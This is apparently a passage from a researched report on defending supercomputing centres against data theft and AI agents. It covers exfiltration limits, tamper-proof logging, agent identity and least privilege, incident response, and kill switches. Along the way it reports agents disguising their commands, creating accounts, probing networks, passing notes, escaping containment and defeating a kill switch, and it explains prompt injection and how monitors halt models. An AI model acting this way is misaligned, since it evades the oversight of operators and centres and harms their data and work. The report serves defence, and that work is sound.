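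On 4 February, a user called airborneshark1 posted on a criminal forum, offering more than 10 petabytes (10,000 terabytes) of the centre's data, according to the *February Cybercrime Update* (2026) from SpyCloud, a company that tracks stolen data. Two days later, an account called FlamingChina posted samples on the messaging service Telegram. The account claimed that the data covered aerospace engineering, military research, bioinformatics and fusion simulation, and was linked to China's main military and civil aircraft makers and its National University of Defense Technology.

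Marc Hofer, a security researcher who writes the blog NetAskari, later contacted someone on Telegram who claimed to be the hacker. According to Hofer's *NSCC hack*, this person claimed to have got in through the centre's VPN and used a botnet, a network of computers under the hacker's control, to copy the data piece by piece over about six months. The person also claimed to still have access and to be negotiating with several buyers. None of the accounts attributes the theft to an AI agent.

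Several experts looked at the samples and thought they were genuine. Dakota Cary, a consultant at the security company SentinelOne, told CNN that they were "exactly what I would expect to see from the supercomputing center". Hofer found reports, manuals, radar data and simulations of weapons striking targets, many of them from 2024 and 2025. One document, marked secret for ten years, was a test report on a bunker-busting weapon. It included models of an aircraft carrier and of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher that Taiwan has bought. *China's massive data leak of military secrets ?* by NetAskari also describes screenshots of the centre's internal folders and user credentials. SpyCloud found a user manual for the centre's computing cluster and a folder on the design of stealthy flying-wing aircraft, and concluded from the screenshots that the data came from Tianjin.

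The samples make some kind of intrusion plausible, but they total only a few gigabytes, less than a millionth of what the seller claimed to have. CNN could not verify where the data came from or how the hacker got in. Hofer, who at first suspected help from an insider, saw a screenshot of storage that held about the claimed amount, but called it "not irrefutable proof". Nobody has published traffic records, a full list of files or other technical evidence that outsiders could check. Fliegerfaust reported that neither the centre nor the Chinese government had commented publicly by 10 April, and no public confirmation appears to have followed.

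The reported prices do not match either. SpyCloud puts the asking price for the full collection at ten units of the cryptocurrency Monero, or about $320. NetAskari reports a $3,000 charge to see the list of contents, followed by an auction. CNN reports thousands of dollars for a preview and hundreds of thousands for the full collection. The first two figures would roughly agree if $320 were the price of one unit of Monero rather than ten. The seller may also have raised the price as the story spread.

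Others doubted the whole story. PC Gamer's *Hackers claim they've breached a Chinese supercomputer* (2026) reports that the malware archivist known as vx-underground had never come across the name FlamingChina, and estimated that storing 10 petabytes would cost between $43,000 and $150,000 a month. The supposed hacker had told Hofer that the botnet also stored the data, which would avoid those bills, but at 100 gigabytes per computer that would take 100,000 computers.

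### Could that much data leave unnoticed?

Six months is about 183 days, so the claim implies an average rate of

10¹⁶ bytes ÷ (183 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 630 megabytes a second,

or about 5 gigabits a second, day and night. That is 55 terabytes a day.

A large research centre might not notice that from its total traffic. Spread over 6,000 clients, it comes to about 9 gigabytes per client per day, which is normal for people who download simulation results. The total would fill half of a 10-gigabit connection but only a twentieth of a 100-gigabit one, and none of the accounts establishes how fast Tianjin's connection is. Cary told CNN that the hacker had reduced the risk of an alert by sending the data to many computers, but did not consider the method especially sophisticated.

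Hofer thought that somebody would eventually have noticed a constant outflow of this size. The file records make the claim even harder to believe. Hofer suggests that 10 petabytes might have been most of the centre's stored data. To copy that much, the intruder would have had to read the files of thousands of unrelated clients. Staff could miss this if they watched only the total traffic, but it would be obvious in any record of which accounts opened which projects' files.

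The rate therefore makes the claim less likely but does not disprove it. It seems more likely that a much smaller theft took place and the seller exaggerated it. Even a smaller theft could have been serious. One per cent of the claimed amount would be 100 terabytes, which over six months averages only 50 megabits a second, about what two or three people use to stream films in high resolution. A centre built for large transfers would not notice so little extra traffic.

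### Limits on outgoing data

A limit on how much data each account can send out would catch transfers too small to stand out in the centre's total traffic. Users connect only through the access zone, so the centre can measure what leaves in one place. Guo and colleagues suggest inspecting a copy of the traffic, so that security checks don't slow down the original. Inspecting a copy can reveal a theft but cannot stop the data from leaving, so a centre would also need a limit.

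If each account could send out 100 gigabytes a day, one account would need 274 years to remove 10 petabytes. Removing it in six months would take about 550 accounts, each sending its full limit every day, which would be hard to miss.

Some users need to move more data than this limit allows. A climate group might have 200 terabytes to send to a partner university, which would take more than five years under the limit. The centre could grant an exception for a named destination and a fixed period. Exceptions would require some paperwork, but few projects would need one.

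The whole Tianjin sample, including the weapons report, would fit into one day's allowance, so protecting small secrets requires a much lower limit, as it does for transfers across an air gap. A restricted centre could apply such a limit to files from export-controlled projects.

### Checking jobs against their projects

Copos and Peisert note that people who apply for time on a supercomputer usually list the programs they expect to use, so the centre can compare their jobs with that list. Jakobsche and Ciorba propose comparing a program with what the user and their group normally run, what the project needs, and what the centre forbids. They do not propose stopping jobs automatically.

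Fixed rules can handle part of job auditing without guesswork. *ASCEND* (2026) describes a system in which users' own AI agents run scientific work on supercomputers, and a program checks each request against the rules before passing it on. The developers tested the program with 30 requests designed to break a rule. It rejected 29 and held the other for a person to decide, because that request was for 10 node-hours (e.g. one node for ten hours) and the program could approve only 8 by itself.

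The agent could also reach the scheduler directly, so the test does not show that the whole system would contain it. A centre could solve this by building the same check into the scheduler, which every job must pass through.

A project check should work well against an agent that uses processors for its own purposes, such as training a model on an account meant for ocean simulations. It is weaker against an agent that copies a project's files using the project's usual tools. It also creates work for honest users, because research changes direction and a new program is often a sign of progress. Asking the user to confirm the change on a separate device would settle most of these cases quickly.

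### Logs that an intruder cannot rewrite

An agent can disguise the commands it runs, as some of OpenAI's did in July. A centre should therefore log the processes the operating system starts, and not rely on logs from the agent's own tools.

An intruder with administrator rights on a node may be able to change the logs kept there. The usual defence is to send each entry immediately to a separate server where the node's administrators have no account. Guo and colleagues recommend central logging, though mainly because it makes large volumes of logs easier to keep and manage. They also warn that nodes without disks have nowhere to save their entries if the central server fails, so staff must respond quickly. Staff should respond just as quickly when a node suddenly stops sending entries, because an intruder may have disabled its logging.

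The server can also make later changes visible by chaining the entries together. It computes a fingerprint h for each entry from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

hₙ = hash(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If somebody alters Monday's log entries, every fingerprint since Monday stops matching. The centre needs to save the latest fingerprint somewhere else periodically, such as on a write-once disc, because an intruder who controls the server could otherwise recalculate the whole chain. Chaining protects only entries the server has already received, so it can't correct one that was false from the start.

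### Letting AI read the alarms

A language model could easily review two hundred alarms a day, which is too many for a small security team. For each one, it could read the job's script, the project description and the user's recent history, then send a person only the few cases it could not explain. Hugging Face already sorts its alerts with a language model. *What Artificial Intelligence can do for High-Performance Computing systems?* (2026) cites an earlier use of machine learning for supercomputer security, *Bearicade*, a 2021 system for managing users and security.

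If the model dismissed 95 per cent of the false alarms and kept 95 per cent of the real ones, the staff would see about 10 false alarms a day, which would take less than two hours to check. The system would still catch the hostile job on about 86 days out of 100, compared with 90 without the model.

Nobody appears to have published figures like these for a supercomputing centre, and the model could do much worse there. Staff could check a random 20 of the dismissed alarms each day, which would take a little over three hours. This would show whether the model's explanations made sense, but the sample would contain too few real intrusions to show how many the model missed. To measure that, staff would have to stage harmless break-ins and count how many led to an alarm that reached a person.

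A classified centre would have to run the model on its isolated network, since the logs are sensitive. The model only needs to read the logs, so the centre can deny it permission to run commands or open users' files.

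## AI agents that the centres admit themselves

A model that only reads logs can do little harm. But centres and their users are also letting in AI agents that edit files, run programs and submit jobs. These agents don't need to break in, because someone with a valid account has given them access.

### The Genesis Mission

The largest plan of this kind is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), directs the energy secretary to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and robotic laboratories with commercial cloud services in a single platform. The platform is meant to include AI agents that explore possible designs, evaluate experimental results and automate routine work. All 17 national laboratories are taking part, along with companies and universities,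 and the Department of Energy (2025) wants to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

The order provided no money. In July 2026 the government presented the mission as a $5 billion effort, with several federal agencies contributing (Washenko, 2026, *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*). By October the first year's total was 297 projects (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*). Two of the weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia, lead 13 projects in areas such as fusion and nuclear fuel (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*). Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs the mission, has rejected reports that his office is diverting other research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes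 Stock One Year In*).

The order gave the department until 21 August 2026 to try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one scientific problem. In mid-September the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), a web page the department keeps updating, still described the platform as something the mission "is building", though a first version may already exist.

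The platform must meet the rules on classification, supply chains and federal cybersecurity. Outside partners must also comply with export controls, and the secretary must set "the highest standards of vetting and authorization of users and collaborators". Users and collaborators are people and organisations, while the order lists agents among the platform's tools, so it doesn't require anyone to vet an agent.

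The people building the platform have thought about this in more detail. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Initiative for Science, National Security, and Innovation* (2026), a set of slides from July, shows planned agents that form hypotheses, set up simulations and run robotic laboratories, and software meant to scale from "one agent to millions". The slides also include advice from a working meeting on Genesis agents, which recommended giving an agent more autonomy only as evidence of its reliability builds up:

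| Level | Example | Minimum controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exploratory analysis | Literature search, help with coding | A log of the agent's steps, a spending cap, a list of permitted tools |
| 2. Supervised workflow | A series of simulations whose course is uncertain | A person reviews the plan and approves costly steps |
| 3. Validated, repeatable workflow | Routine analysis or preparation of data | Fixed software versions, repeated tests, signed outputs |
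| 4. Facility or safety-relevant work | Control of instruments, use of scarce or regulated resources | A fixed protocol, least privilege, independent monitoring, a kill switch |

Least privilege means giving an agent no more access than its task needs. In this scheme it appears only at the top level, though lower levels seem to need it too. A coding agent is at level 1, but if it runs under an engineer's account, it can open every file the engineer can. The levels rank agents by how risky their task is, but an agent that strays from its task is limited only by its access.

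### AI models on classified machines

Los Alamos National Laboratory already runs a commercial model on a classified network. In January 2025 it announced that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 combined processor and graphics chips that had opened the year before (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). The laboratory had always planned to move Venado to a secure network after doing some open science. It reported that by late August it had done so and was running OpenAI's o3 there. Researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia share the machine, and their work on it includes studying how plutonium ages.

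Los Alamos has not said whether o3 can run commands on Venado. This matters because a model that can run commands is an agent and can look for files itself, whereas one that only answers questions gets only what its users choose to show it.

Because of the isolation, the laboratory also has to monitor the model itself and switch it off if necessary. Unlike Anthropic during the espionage campaign of 2025, OpenAI presumably cannot monitor o3 in real time on a classified network or switch it off from outside.

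NNSA (2026) announced in July that two new supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, will use processors meant for AI agents as well as ordinary simulations. It expects both to be in full service in 2027 and 2028.

Anthropic and Google also have arrangements with the laboratories, but the best-known are cloud services for unclassified work. Anthropic announced in July 2025 that Livermore was giving its staff of about 10,000 access to Claude. In December 2025 Google DeepMind offered scientists at all 17 laboratories its AI co-scientist, a group of agents that propose and criticise hypotheses.

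### Whose authority an agent uses

An agent needs permission to act on a supercomputer. It can use a user's login or a service account that the centre has set up for automated work, or it can present a token to a programming interface (API) that accepts only certain kinds of request. The choice determines what the centre can see of the agent's activity and how precisely it can cut the agent off.

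| How the agent gets access | What the centre sees | What the centre can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| A user's login, with the agent running on the supercomputer | The agent's program and its commands, under the user's name | The agent's program alone |
| A user's login, with the agent running on a laptop | Commands that look like the user's own | The user's connections or whole account |
| A service account | Commands under a separate name | That account, while the user keeps working |
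| An API token | Each request, and which token came with it | That token |

An agent's easiest way onto a centre's machines is to borrow a user's login, which also gives the centre the least information. In *Getting started with Claude Code on Perlmutter*, NERSC says it wants users to run Claude Code on Perlmutter, its main supercomputer, where it has begun to install safeguards against troublesome agents. If Claude runs elsewhere and opens its own connection, it appears on Perlmutter as the user and those safeguards do not apply.

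A service account lets the centre tell automated work from a person's. If several people or agents share the account, the centre may still not know who is responsible, so each account needs a named owner.

API tokens can be the narrowest credentials. One might let an agent check on a job but not delete a file. Many tokens are much broader, though, and last a long time. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of its identity specialists, points out that an ordinary token works for anyone who has a copy, and that people often leave tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. Newer standards fix part of this problem by tying the token to a private key, so a stolen copy is useless without the key.

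An agent may also bring a credential that the centre does not control. The key that connects a user to Perlmutter lasts about 24 hours, but Claude Code can connect to Anthropic's service with a token that lasts a year. A thief who copied that token could not log in to Perlmutter with it but could use the owner's Claude account, and NERSC could not cancel the token.

### What the centres' rules allow

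Several academic centres have published rules for AI coding agents that hold the user responsible. Purdue RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette* makes users accountable for what an agent does "exactly as if you had typed it yourself". CHTC, a computing centre at the University of Wisconsin, warns that "the agent did it" is no excuse. These rules give users good reason to be careful, but users may not be able to follow what the agent is doing. Purdue notes that an agent can issue commands faster than anyone can read them.

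The centres disagree about how much an agent may do alone. The University of Arizona's *Agentic AI* sets some of the strictest rules. Users may run an agent if they review and approve its commands, but the university prohibits unattended agents, agents that submit jobs independently, and agents that start other agents. Its fuller *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* explains that agents may bypass safeguards or act in ways that are hard to reconstruct afterwards. *Using Agentic Coding Assistants*, from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), tells users not to turn on the mode that lets an assistant run commands without asking.

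NERSC is more permissive. It recommends a mode in which the agent can change files only inside one working folder, and it accepts full autonomy inside a container that has no network connection and cannot alter the project's data. In the one-folder mode, the agent can still read everything the user can. That is reasonable at NERSC, which keeps classified and export-controlled data off its systems. At a restricted centre, reading would be the main danger, because most agents send what they read to a model in a company's data centre. LUMI's *AI agent guide* forbids users to process confidential data with an agent. It also forbids giving their login to an agent on a system they do not control, such as an online chatbot, but it allows an agent on their own workstation to use the keys stored there.

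A rule like this depends on the user obeying it. The University of Southern California also enforces some of its rules in software. USC CARC's *AI Coding Agents* describes three layers of control. The first is a file of instructions about the cluster, which the model reads at the start of each session but could ignore. The second is a fixed list of permissions that ordinary users cannot loosen. It stops the agent from reading private login keys, for example, and turns off the mode that skips approvals. The third is a small program that checks each command or file action before the agent carries it out, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user, and records the decision. It blocks a command that would destroy another group's data even if the file permissions would allow it.

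The centre's staff tested the checking program on hundreds of invented actions, then ran the agents through more than 60 real scenarios during a maintenance period. They haven't published how often the agents got past the program. They acknowledge that users can install a separate copy of the Codex agent that the centre's settings don't govern. A firm boundary would also need controls on the network and on credentials. The system should prevent many accidents by well-meaning users, but it wouldn't stop an agent whose owner wanted to avoid it.

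### Exceeding the task, and obeying the wrong text

An agent that a centre admits could do more than its user intended, as agents did repeatedly in 2026. NIST's identity specialists warn that even an agent with strictly limited access may exploit a flaw or use a forgotten credential to reach its goal. On a supercomputer, damage to files may be permanent. LUMI, for example, does not back up its users' files.

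The agent could also take instructions from someone other than its user. A language model receives its user's request and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions. If a web page or a program's documentation contains text written to redirect agents, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The person who wrote the text doesn't need an account, a token or vetting at the centre, because the agent already has all of these through its user. While it follows the text, it is in effect a directed agent.

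LUMI advises users to be cautious about which sites and repositories an agent can browse, and to prefer agents that ask for confirmation. That helps, but a researcher can't inspect every page an agent reads. A stronger precaution is to use two agents, one that can read outside material but not change anything, and another that can run commands but never sees that material. The second agent would still need protection from whatever the first passed on. For example, it could accept only numbers or choices from a fixed list.

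The same concern applies to isolated networks, because people regularly bring papers, manuals and source code onto them. Malware scans aren't designed to assess how the text in these files might affect a model's actions.

### Why centres let agents in anyway

The main argument for admitting agents is that they save researchers a lot of time. NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, hopes the new Los Alamos machines will cut discovery time "from months to minutes". Neither that gain nor the goal of doubling scientific productivity is a measured result. But researchers already choose to use agents for everyday work such as writing job scripts and finding out why a program crashed, and USC calls agents an essential part of research. Agents could also help defenders by sorting alarms and reading software updates before staff install them.

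A ban on agents is also hard to enforce, because a centre can't easily tell an agent on a user's laptop from the user. Banning agents may mostly drive them to laptops, where the centre sees least. NERSC instead gives agents an approved place to run and puts safeguards there, which at least keeps them visible. Arizona's ban has some value even if enforcement is patchy, since it lets staff stop a runaway agent at once without arguing about whether it was allowed.

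The more sensitive the data, the stronger the argument for caution. At an open centre, a research group might lose its files or a few weeks of processing time to a bad mistake. A similar mistake at a weapons laboratory might corrupt a simulation that people rely on to assess a warhead.

Open-science centres therefore seem better off admitting agents under enforced limits than trying to keep them out. A classified centre has less reason to admit agents quickly, because it controls every machine on its network and can enforce a ban much more easily, and because a model that only answers questions may provide a good part of the benefit. The centre could then allow agents to run commands for one type of task at a time.

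### Giving each agent its own identity

NIST has begun work on how organisations should identify agents and limit what they can do. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft NIST published in February 2026, proposes a project to adapt existing identity standards to agents. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project is at an early stage and aims to produce a practical guide. Its page at NIST's cybersecurity centre, NCCoE, is titled *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is short for super intelligence). It summarises the responses and invites further comments. The first phase covers agents that an organisation deploys itself, not agents from untrusted sources, so it will help with admitted agents much more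 than with intruders.

The basic proposal is to give each agent its own identity and credentials, tied to the person who runs it. On a supercomputer, an engineer's agent would log in under its own name, and the scheduler would record its jobs separately from the engineer's. If the agent misbehaved, staff could disable it while the engineer kept working. Its credentials should last no longer than the task.

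It would also have narrower permissions than the engineer. If U is everything the user may do and T is everything the task requires, the agent should get only what is in both:

A = U ∩ T

If the agent starts a helper for a smaller task T′, the helper gets

A′ = A ∩ T′,

so authority can shrink as agents pass it on but can never grow. An engineer with access to 12 projects could give an agent one project's files to read and one folder to write in. Hostile text that redirected the agent could then do no harm to the other 11, unless the agent found a flaw in the system that enforces the limit.

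T is hard to know. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can set least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable" in advance. If T is too small, the agent keeps stopping, and its frustrated user may go back to lending it a full login. If T is too large, it barely restricts the agent. A centre could start with a small T and let the agent ask for more, but a person would have to answer those requests.

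Approval requests have to be rare. An agent that proposed a command every 20 seconds would ask 1,440 times in an eight-hour day, and its user would soon develop what NERSC calls approval fatigue. If only one command in 200 needed approval, there would be about seven requests a day, and the user could think about each one. Agents should therefore need approval only for consequential actions, such as deleting results, starting a very large job or sending controlled data off the machine. NIST's specialists also mention approving a plan in advance, so that the agent has to ask again only if it departs from it.

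The last proposal is a record that links each action to a responsible person. The Genesis working meeting's version, called an Agent Run Record, would hold the user's name, the task and its limits, the model version, every use of a tool, and every human approval or veto. An investigator could use it to see whether an engineer had ordered a deletion, approved it or known nothing about it, which a log under a shared login cannot show. Staff would still need to check the record against the operating system's log, because agents can disguise their commands.

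These measures work only on agents that users declare. Someone in a hurry can still start an agent under their own login. NIST's specialists expect people to keep sharing credentials with consumer agents until the secure way is also easy, and the same is probably true of researchers. If getting an identity for an agent takes a form and a week's wait, many researchers will lend it their own login, but few would do so if the centre could issue an identity in a minute.

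## Incident response and shutdown

If every declared agent has its own identity, staff can switch one off without locking out its owner. An undeclared agent or an outside intruder is harder to stop, because staff first have to work out which accounts, jobs and connections it is using.

*Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), a CISA alert from 30 November, reports numerous incidents in which attackers used AI agents against US federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. According to CISA, the attackers use the same methods against the same weaknesses as before, but they work faster and reach more targets. A centre's existing response plan therefore probably contains the right steps but may allow too much time for them.

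### What staff do after an alert

Staff first confirm the alert by comparing it with other records and asking the user. They should phone the user on a number the centre already holds, because an intruder who controls the user's laptop could answer an email. To save time during an incident, CISA recommends deciding in advance who may act and which containment measures they may take without seeking approval.

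The next step is to suspend the account. Disabling a login may block only new connections, so staff also have to end open sessions, cancel keys and API tokens, and remove queued jobs, which could otherwise start days later. Saul (2026), who runs an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to list their service accounts, API keys and other non-human identities before an incident. This list matters more when the intruder can create accounts, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

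Staff can then kill the intruder's jobs or freeze them. Killing a job frees the nodes but destroys whatever was in their memory, which may be the best evidence of what the intruder did. Freezing it gives staff time to copy the memory, though they can't copy all of it. Copying 512 gigabytes of memory from one node takes about eight and a half minutes at one gigabyte a second, and the copies from a thousand such nodes would fill 512 terabytes. It is more realistic to copy the memory of a few nodes and restart the rest.

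Cutting the centre's outside links stops data from leaving. It also cuts an agent off from its model if the model runs in a distant data centre. If the model runs on the centre's own processors, staff have to stop that job.

A classified centre has no internet link to cut, but it may have to disconnect from other classified sites. Its staff also can't log in from home, so at night somebody may have to drive to the building before they can respond. Requiring people to be on site usually hinders an intruder, but here it slows the defenders.

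Finally, staff warn other centres, rebuild the affected systems from clean copies and issue new credentials. They should issue the credentials after the rebuild, since an intruder still on the machine could steal the new ones too.

### Nine days offline

In May 2020, intruders used stolen logins to move between European centres. These intrusions show how long the steps can take. ARCHER's team in Edinburgh closed logins on 11 May. SecurityWeek reported that the team advised users to change their passwords and keys on any other system where they had reused them. Later that week the team brought in Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the machine's manufacturer, and said service would not return before 15 May, according to TechNadu's *The “ARCHER” Supercomputer in the UK Suffered a Security Breach* (2020). The Independent reported that the team then postponed the expected return to the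 following week.

Davenport gives a more exact timeline for Balena, the University of Bath's smaller machine:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Monday 11 May, 23:23 | Balena's manager, on paternity leave, forwards a warning about ARCHER |
| Tuesday 12 May, 13:36 | Staff start working on it together |
| Tuesday, 16:16 | The security manager reports that one account has onward access to Balena |
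| Tuesday, 18:07 | Davenport approves a temporary block on outgoing access |
| Wednesday 13 May, 14:40 | The system administrator concludes that someone has broken into Balena |
| Wednesday, 15:27 | Staff tell users that Balena is offline |
| Wednesday, 23:58 | Details of files the intruder left elsewhere arrive from another centre |
| Friday 22 May, 15:19 | Balena returns to service |

Users were locked out for almost exactly nine days. The machine was offline 47 minutes after the administrator was convinced, but the team did not assemble until 14 hours after the first warning. The warning was an email with a weak subject line, and it arrived late at night during the pandemic, when no IT staff were on campus. Bath had no incident plan for its supercomputer. On Wednesday morning Davenport discovered that the university's mail system was classifying the team's messages about the incident as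 spam.

Rebuilding was slow for other reasons. Balena ran an old version of Linux, and the company that had assembled the machine had gone out of business. The administrator tried to install a newer version but ran into trouble with the storage system, which came from a different supplier. Nobody knew which flaw the intruder had used or whether the newer version would fix it, so the team settled for patching the old one.

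The team also had to decide how many passwords to reset. Balena used the same passwords as the rest of the university, which had 25,000 users and was about to hold its first online exams. Davenport required new passwords only from people who had used Balena during the attack. That was reasonable for a machine whose policy barred sensitive data, but it would be much harder to defend at a restricted centre.

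Like ARCHER, the regional machine Isambard kept running jobs after it went offline, until staff removed the remaining jobs and began patching, according to HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020). Part of Isambard was still offline on 26 May, although its staff had found no evidence that the intruder got in. Letting jobs run saves a lot of work, and it is fairly safe against a person who has to log in to do anything. It is riskier against an AI agent, whose program could be one of the jobs. A centre that suspects an agent should at least block outside connections from the compute nodes and stop any job it can't match to a known project.

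Bath has since bought a machine with two interchangeable sets of head nodes, the computers through which staff and users control the rest. Staff can prepare one clean set while the other is in use. The design was meant to make updates easier, but it should also shorten the next rebuild.

### How much an intruder can do in an hour

If staff take time T to contain an intruder that acts once every s seconds, and n copies of it work in parallel, the number of actions is

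N = n × T ÷ s.

If defenders respond after an hour, an agent that acts every five seconds will have taken 720 actions before then, and a person who acts every minute will have taken 60.

| Response time | Person, one action a minute | One agent, one action every 5 seconds | 100 such agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 0 or 1 | 7 | 700 |
| 10 minutes | 10 | 120 | 12,000 |
| 1 hour | 60 | 720 | 72,000 |
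| 40 hours (Bath) | 2,400 | 28,800 | 2,880,000 |

The person's last figure is too high because people sleep. The agents' figures also overstate their progress, because many of their actions fail and others have to wait. A job may sit in the queue, and a large file takes as long to copy for an agent as for a person. Over a link of 10 gigabits a second, no intruder can remove more than 4.5 terabytes in an hour. Agents working in parallel may also duplicate each other's work, as METR found they did in July.

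Allowing for this can shrink the agent's lead considerably. Suppose both intruders spend a third of the hour waiting, and one in 20 of the agent's remaining actions achieves something, compared with one in five of the person's. The agent then makes 24 useful steps and the person makes eight, so the agent is three times as fast rather than twelve. These rates are invented, and a more capable agent would waste fewer actions.

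Counting actions also doesn't show how much each one matters, since a single command can delete a project's only copy of its results. The calculation covers only the time after the alert, and the intruder may have been active for days before it.

### The October 2026 guidance

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, July 2025) called for emergency plans for cases where people can no longer adequately constrain an autonomous AI. Fifteen months later, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the first detailed advice from American agencies on a related problem. It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing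 for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) describes it as the government's most detailed guidance on securing AI test environments.

The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. They define a cybersecurity incident by the system or information under threat. If an undirected agent escaped from a developer and entered a supercomputing centre, the developer would have a control incident and the centre would have a cybersecurity incident. A break-in by a directed agent would not be a control incident, because somebody told the agent to do it. The agencies treat prompt injection the same way.

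An admitted agent that opened another project's files on its own initiative would cause a control incident at the centre itself. The guidance fits that case best, since the agencies note that the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy agents. Much of it is useful for the other cases too:

| Practice | Use at a centre that did not build the model |
|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Applies fully: narrow access, monitored exits and a fast way to stop activity |
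| 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Applies fully, especially drills and a channel for warnings from outside |
| 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity | Applies to accounts, jobs and traffic, but the centre may not see the model's reasoning |
| 4. Testing and protecting the monitors | Applies fully |
| 5. Collecting and analysing evidence | Applies to the centre's own logs, while the developer may hold the agent's full record |
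| 6. Stopping undesired activity | The centre can stop jobs and connections, but not a model that runs elsewhere |
| 7. Checking containment before a restart | The centre can repair its own machine, but not the developer's test environment |
| 8. Coordinating with affected parties | Applies, though the centre may be the affected party |
| 9. Notifying government | Applies, and is often a legal duty |
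| 10. Sharing information publicly | Open centres can do this more freely than classified ones |

Under the first practice, the agencies advise designing security controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit flaws and wrong settings. They also recommend writing a policy that sets the response to each kind of incident and using software to enforce it automatically.

The second practice includes setting criteria for near misses, which are events that could foreseeably have led to a control incident. OpenAI's alert of 27 June, when agents were probing its network, would probably have qualified. If OpenAI had followed the seventh practice in July, it might not have restarted its tests while agents could still pass notes to each other. A centre takes a similar risk if it reopens, as Bath did, without knowing how an intruder became an administrator.

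The guidance is much less complete for an organisation attacked by somebody else's agent. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that it leaves victims dangerously exposed. A checklist from the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, covers part of what is missing. It includes questions about whether an organisation knows whom to call and what to request if a supplier's internal AI test breaks into its systems, and whether it could prove that nobody had altered its files or only report finding no evidence of it. Bath could only report finding no evidence of alteration, and on 19 May it had no evidence either way on whether the intruder had taken anything. A weapons laboratory would need stronger evidence that its files were unaltered, which it could prepare for by keeping fingerprints of important files on a separate system.

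The checklist also covers the possibility that a company's AI model will refuse to examine the evidence during an incident. A commercial model's safeguards may misclassify an investigator's attack records as a request to hack something. A supercomputing centre could run an open-weight model on processors reserved for emergencies, and test beforehand that the model will analyse such records.

### Stopping a model at its source

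A model's developer has a way to stop it that the victim of an intrusion lacks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an earlier kill switch failed in September.

The new system stops an agent by revoking its permission to use its model. The agent has to send the model a request for each new step, and the model's server checks whether the job still has permission to run. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix, explains that another AI model watches the jobs and can raise an alarm or pause one directly. A halted job's next request gets no answer. Halting a job can take up to 35 seconds because servers briefly store recent permissions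 instead of looking them up at every step. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, model output also stops if the control system itself goes down, so an agent could not free itself by disabling it.

The 35 seconds start when a person or a monitor decides to stop the job, so a faster switch would not have helped in June, when OpenAI's on-call staff let the run continue. Stopping the model also does not cancel the jobs an agent has already submitted. A script could go on deleting files, so staff still have to stop those jobs.

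A supercomputing centre cannot halt a model that runs elsewhere. It can cut the connection or, if it can identify the model's provider, ask the provider to close the account. When Hugging Face announced its break-in, it did not know whose agents had attacked it. Anthropic spent about ten days closing the accounts behind the 2025 espionage campaign. If the attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, there is no provider to ask.

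A centre that hosts its own model could copy OpenAI's method. Los Alamos, for example, could configure its o3 server to check each request against a list of permitted users and jobs.

### When shutdown should be automatic

Since deciding takes longer than acting, a centre could let software decide. That is worthwhile when the expected harm it prevents exceeds the cost of stopping. If p is the chance that an alarm is real, L the loss that immediate action would prevent, and C the cost of stopping, the centre should act automatically when

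p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L.

Most long jobs save their progress periodically, so an emergency stop on a machine with 10,000 nodes might destroy one hour of work on each node. Restarting the machine might take another five hours, bringing the total loss to 60,000 node-hours. Pausing one user's 20 nodes for an hour would use up only 20. If immediate action would prevent a loss equivalent to 100,000 node-hours, stopping the whole machine makes sense only if the alarm is more than 60 per cent likely to be real, whereas pausing the one user makes sense even if that probability is as low as 1 in 5,000.

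Almost any plausible alarm would therefore justify a pause, but very few would justify a full shutdown. This calculation treats each alarm separately, however, and 200 false alarms a day could interrupt a fifth of a centre's 1,000 users, who would not tolerate that for long. The loss from stolen weapons designs is also hard to estimate in money, so a classified centre might reasonably accept several needless shutdowns a year to prevent one theft.

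Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) considers ordinary incident plans poorly suited to AI systems, whose reasons for acting may be impossible to observe. It warns that staff who can't tell how far an incident reaches may suspend far more than they need to. Recording which agent started which job, as the Genesis working meeting recommended, would help a centre stop only the jobs involved.

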